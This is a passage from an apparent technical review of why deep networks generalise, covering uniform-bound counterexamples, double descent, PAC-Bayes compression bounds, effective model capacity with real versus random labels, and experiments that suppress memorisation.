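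The altered dataset is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small share of datasets, at most a quarter in the theorem, but at least half of all datasets then remain along with their altered versions. For some of these pairs, the classifier misclassifies every example in the altered dataset, although its error on new data is close to zero. The bound therefore has to be close to 1, even if it covers only classifiers that generalise almost perfectly.

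Nagarajan and Kolter found the same with a wide ReLU network trained by SGD to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of the moved points, although its test error kept falling with more training data. They conjecture that SGD finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training points. If so, the irregularities hardly affect predictions on new data, but they still count as complexity in a uniform bound.

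The result covers particular constructions, hence the "may" in the paper's title, and it does not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with weight decay. It also does not distinguish SGD from full-batch gradient descent, because the linear classifier reaches the same final weights with any batch size.

### Low capacity is enough but not necessary

Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) argue in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that the apparent paradox comes from misreading the classical theorems. These prove that a small class capacity implies a small generalisation gap, but not the converse, so a network with a huge capacity and a small gap does not contradict them. Other theorems show that high capacity can harm generalisation, but their proofs use a data distribution chosen to be bad, and real data, such as photographs of cats and dogs, need not resemble it.

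Kawaguchi and colleagues also point out that the generalisation gap depends only on the trained function, the data distribution and the training set, not on the other functions the architecture could have computed. An algorithm could have access to functions that memorise any dataset and still always return one that generalises.

A model can also generalise well when its weights have a large norm. Suppose a linear model has three weights, the training input is (1, 0, 0), the test input is (0, 1, 0) and the true weights are (1, 1, 0). The weights (1, 1, 1000) predict both targets perfectly, although their norm is about 700 times as large. This shows that large weights are compatible with good generalisation, but it does not explain why real networks generalise. Kawaguchi and colleagues leave open the problem of characterising the generalisation gap from the trained function and the data alone.

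### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) made double descent widely known, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the effect back to at least 1989. In linear regression, we can calculate the effect exactly. Suppose the inputs of 100 training examples are independent Gaussian numbers and the targets are pure noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction for a new example is then zero, and any other prediction comes from fitting noise. Gradient descent from zero ends at the solution with the smallest norm. With p weights, the expected squared error of this solution exceeds that of the best prediction by p/(99 − p) if p is below 99, and by 100/(p − 101) if p is above 101.

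| Number of weights | Samples the model can fit with arbitrary targets | Added squared error on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 102 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.11 |

The models with 50 and 200 weights generalise equally well, although the larger can fit four times as many samples. With about 100 weights, fitting the noise requires very large weights. With 1,000 weights, many solutions fit the data exactly, and the one with the smallest norm spreads the noise thinly over all the weights.

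Zhao describes double descent as largely about variance, meaning how much the trained model changes with the training sample. It does not imply that larger models always generalise better, because extra weights reduce the error caused by noise but can also make the model recover less of the true rule. In the same regression problem, if the targets follow a true linear rule, the smallest-norm solution with 1,000 weights captures on average only a tenth of the squared norm of the true weights.

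So the number of samples that a model can fit matters mainly relative to the number it has to fit. Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis, which *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates, is that any change in training that raises EMC should lower test error when EMC is well below or far above the size of the training set. When the two are close, a higher EMC can help or hurt. If this is right, we cannot infer from SGD's higher EMC alone whether it generalises better or worse than full-batch gradient descent.

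Some researchers doubt that parameter count is the right horizontal axis for plots of double descent. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many effective parameters a network uses on unseen inputs, and reports that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions by this measure. This would reconcile double descent with the old U-shaped curve. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that the second descent in the original MNIST experiment may be an artefact, because it began exactly where the experimenters changed how they initialised the weights. On CIFAR images, however, double descent appeared even with the same initialisation throughout.

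The effect is also less common in practice than its fame suggests. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), it generally does not appear when researchers measure how language models and vision transformers improve with size, possibly because of practices such as early stopping. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that rigorous theory covers linear regression and similar models, but a complete account is still missing.

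### What PAC-Bayes bounds measure

PAC-Bayes bounds depend on which functions one expected before seeing the data, and not on how many functions the network could compute. In the simplest version, one first gives every function h a share P(h), so that all the shares add up to at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training samples, every function then satisfies

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

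For a single function chosen in advance, the probability that its error on new data exceeds its training error by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). We then choose a limit t for each function so that this bound equals δ times the function's share. Since the shares add up to at most 1, the probability that any function exceeds its limit is at most δ. A function with a large share gets a tight limit, however many other functions there are. Full PAC-Bayes bounds cover a distribution over functions instead of a single one, and Wilson uses the name for both.

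A common choice is to halve the share for every extra bit needed to describe the function. The logarithm of 1/P(h) is then about 0.69 times the length of the description in bits, so a trained network gets a good guarantee if it compresses to a small file. With 50,000 samples, keeping the gap to at most 10 percentage points allows a description of only about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. For a network with a million weights stored at 32 bits each, the limit on the gap is about 1,500 percentage points, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 100.

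Listing 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and no general method can describe them in fewer. A network that has memorised them needs at least about as many bits, so the bound limits the gap between training and test error only to 107 percentage points, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 100. Real labels follow patterns, so a network can fit most of them with a much shorter description. With the same architecture, the bound can therefore be small for real labels and uninformative for random ones, unlike a bound based on class capacity.

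Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, obtained short descriptions of networks by training them along a limited number of random directions in weight space and coarsely rounding the result. Using a prior fixed before seeing any data, they guaranteed a test error of at most 11.6% on MNIST, 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 93.5% on ImageNet. The bound was 100% when the CIFAR-10 labels were shuffled. Shuffling the pixels made convolutional networks much harder to compress but made no difference to fully connected ones.

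Lotfi and colleagues also compared the best bounds for SGD and full-batch gradient descent, which were 11.55% and 11.20% on MNIST, and 74.68% and 75.3% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They conclude that SGD's implicit biases may help but are not needed to understand why networks generalise. The CIFAR-10 bounds are too loose to reveal differences of one or two percentage points, the gap between methods in the later stages of Geiping and colleagues' experiments.

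### Wilson's defence

Wilson, who also worked on these bounds, argues that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". The argument centres on soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not exclude any others. For example, Wilson fits a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power, under a penalty that doubles with each power. The polynomial can fit pure noise perfectly, but on smooth data it uses mainly the low powers and gives a reasonable curve. A model much simpler than a neural network can therefore both memorise noise and generalise from structured data.

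This is a good answer to the claim that the random-label experiments refute all theories of generalisation, but it explains less convincingly why neural networks in particular end up at compressible functions. In the polynomial, the penalty creates the preference for compressible functions, whereas in a network that preference has to come from the architecture, the number of parameters or the training procedure. Wilson suggests that compressible solutions take up more of the weight space in larger networks, but says the reason is an open question.

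The most impressive figure Wilson cites in the defence is a guaranteed error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Lotfi and colleagues obtained it by training a network on one part of the data, using that network to set the shares, and applying the bound to the other part. They argue that such bounds explain little, because nearly all the learning happens in the first stage, which the bound does not cover. The result is close to measuring the error on held-out images. Their bound for the whole of training is an error of at most 58.2%.

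Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds favour networks with fewer parameters, although larger networks tend to generalise better. Wilson points to later bounds that tighten as models grow.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly uninformative in their counterexamples. Removing the noise weights from their linear classifier gives one that generalises and has a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier. Similarly, a bound for a compressed network proves nothing about the uncompressed network. Wilson replies that compressed networks often perform almost as well as the originals, which makes the bounds useful in practice. Compressibility is also a sufficient condition for generalisation, and Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that it is necessary.

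### Does the gain from real labels predict generalisation?

In the most direct empirical test, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured the EMC of convolutional and fully connected networks of various configurations, with correct labels and with random ones. They then calculated the percentage by which EMC was higher with correct labels. Networks with a higher percentage tended to have a smaller generalisation gap, with a correlation of −0.93 among convolutional networks and −0.87 among fully connected ones.

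PAC-Bayes gives a rough connection between the number of samples a network can fit and its generalisation gap. Suppose a network can store a fixed number of bits, and a random label from ten classes uses 3.3 of them. If the network can fit nine times as many real labels, each uses 0.37 bits, and the bound on the gap at that limit is about 36 percentage points. If it can fit 18 times as many, the bound is about 25 points. But the assumption of fixed storage is doubtful, because Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that networks fitted more random labels when there were more classes, even though each label then carries more information.

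The correlation is also close to circular. In the earlier example, a network learns a rule and memorises the exceptions. If the rule is right for a share a of real images, and there are K classes, the ratio between the two fitting capacities is

$$\frac{\text{samples fitted, correct labels}}{\text{samples fitted, random labels}}=\frac{1-1/K}{1-a}$$

The room for exceptions cancels out of the ratio. A network that fits its training set perfectly and follows the rule on new images has a generalisation gap of 1 − a, which is the denominator, so the ratio is another way of writing the gap. With ten classes, a gap of 10 points gives a ratio of 9 and a gap of 5 points gives 18, however much the network can memorise.

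Suppose five networks with 100 classes have gaps of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 points. The formula gives ratios from 2.5 down to 1.65, and their correlation with the gap is −0.99. We would expect the measured correlations if correct labels were easier to fit simply because the network had learned a rule that also works on new images. In that case, the correlations would not show that a preference for real labels causes good generalisation.

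The result is informative because real networks could have behaved differently from the example. An optimiser or architecture might have made real images easier to memorise one by one, which would have raised the ratio without improving test accuracy. The strong correlations suggest that this was not the main effect. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also found that convolutional networks fitted more randomly labelled samples than fully connected networks and vision transformers did, so generalisation cannot be the only reason for their higher EMC. Among image datasets, EMC was highest on MNIST, where networks classify more than 99% of test images correctly, and lowest on ImageNet, which is much harder.

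However, "predict" somewhat overstates this result. Measuring EMC takes many training runs and many correctly labelled images, and holding back some of those images would reveal the gap directly. The networks also differed in size, which could affect both the ratio and the gap. A stricter test would be to choose a formula using some architectures, use it to predict the gap for others, and compare it with something easier to measure, such as test accuracy after training on a small sample.

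### Regularisers separate fitting from generalisation

Regularisers provide evidence that does not depend on this ratio. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured how three of them change the EMC of a convolutional network on ImageNet-20MS. Weight decay lowered it, as did label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class a probability somewhat below 100%. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) steers training towards flatter solutions by calculating each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. It improved generalisation but did not lower EMC, even when the labels were random.

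A regulariser can thus improve test accuracy without reducing how much the network can fit. Similarly, in the linear example, gradient descent finds the smallest exact solution and can still fit any target. The lower EMC with label smoothing is harder to interpret because label smoothing changes the loss, and a minimum of the new loss need not be a minimum of the original one.

SAM may also contradict the idea that networks with a larger gain from real labels generalise better. If SAM left EMC unchanged for both correct and random labels, the percentage gain would be the same as with ordinary training, even though the network generalised better. If SAM raised EMC only for correct labels, the gain would rise along with generalisation. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues emphasise that SAM did not reduce capacity, but they do not report its percentage gain.

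### When suppressing memorisation helps and when it hurts

Becker and colleagues tested the link by intervening in training. They gave each training image a fixed random label as well as its true one, and trained an extra output layer to predict the random label from the network's final internal representation. The rest of the network trained only on the true labels. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the extra layer still predicted about 70% of the random labels at the end of training, so the representation contained enough detail to identify most images. They then added a penalty that pushed the network towards representations from which the extra layer could not predict the random labels.

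On ImageNet, the penalty lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. Reshuffling the random labels in every epoch, so that there was nothing to memorise, removed the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the penalty also reduced random-label accuracy to chance, but training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell. This happened with both a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which suggests that the dataset, not the architecture, was the cause.

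Becker and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how well the training set covers the data. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and ImageNet about 1,300. When they trained on subsets of ImageNet, the penalty helped only when they kept a large fraction of the images. They base this explanation partly on Feldman's argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a model has to memorise rare examples to predict well.

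A class such as "bird" contains many subtypes, for example different species seen from different angles, and most of them are uncommon. If a training set contains one example of a subtype and its label does not follow from the other examples, the model can only fit it by memorising it. This helps if the subtype turns up again in new data, but achieves little if the example is a one-off. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the best policy is to memorise in both.

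Feldman calculated how much the error rises when a model fails to fit samples that are the only one of their subtype. With 50,000 samples drawn from 50,000 subtypes, where the i-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the samples are of this kind. Failing to fit one of them raises the expected error by about 0.47/50,000. Failing to fit all 8,500 or so raises it by about 8 percentage points, or about 7 if the model guesses among ten classes and is right a tenth of the time. This is a substantial increase, since the best achievable error in this setting is about 15%.

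The argument extends to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its subtype, its label is the best available guess, so the model should fit it even though it may be wrong. When the subtype has many other examples, the model can learn the correct label from them, and memorising a wrong one can do harm. Consistent with this, Becker and colleagues found that suppressing memorisation substantially improved test accuracy once they had corrupted some ImageNet labels.

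Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the theory on trained networks. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), they report that networks memorise outliers and mislabelled images, but also examples that significantly improve accuracy on visually similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the idea to test examples that combine rare features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical datasets, and that memorisation can reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong.

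Chatterjee and Zielinski's six-weight example shows both effects when they replace the average gradient with the median, taken separately for each weight. In the "real" dataset, each individual feature's weight gets a nonzero gradient from only one of the four training examples, so its median gradient is zero. The shared feature's weight gets a nonzero gradient from all four, so training changes only that weight and the model learns the rule that is correct for every new example. The "random" dataset has no shared feature, so the median is zero for every weight and the model learns nothing.

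Now suppose the training set also contains an example whose label depends on a feature that no other example has. Ordinary gradient descent learns this feature, so the network also predicts correctly on new examples of the same rare kind, but training with median gradients never learns it. Whether removing the ability to memorise helps therefore depends on how much of the unusual data is noise and how much is rare but genuine.

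Another experiment by Becker and colleagues fits this account. They trained a network on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images. The penalty stopped the network from learning classes with fewer than 80 training images, and its effect on larger classes varied.

The CIFAR-100 result fits less well. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model gets the example right when it trains on it and usually gets it wrong otherwise. The difference in accuracy between these two cases, averaged over examples and possible training sets, equals the expected generalisation gap. The penalty left training accuracy on CIFAR-100 unchanged and lowered test accuracy, so the gap grew. By Feldman's definition, the network memorised more labels with the penalty, even though the extra layer could no longer identify individual images.

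Feldman's scores and the accuracy of the extra layer were almost unrelated across CIFAR-100 images, with a correlation of 0.08. Near-duplicates are another part of the explanation. Some CIFAR-100 test images closely resemble training images, so remembering individual pictures helps a network on the test. The penalty did less harm on a version of the dataset without these duplicates.

When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only to the final layer of the vision transformer, random labels became easier to predict from several earlier layers. When they applied it to every layer, random-label accuracy fell throughout, but test accuracy no longer improved. The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet may therefore depend on where the network keeps information about individual images as well as how much it keeps.
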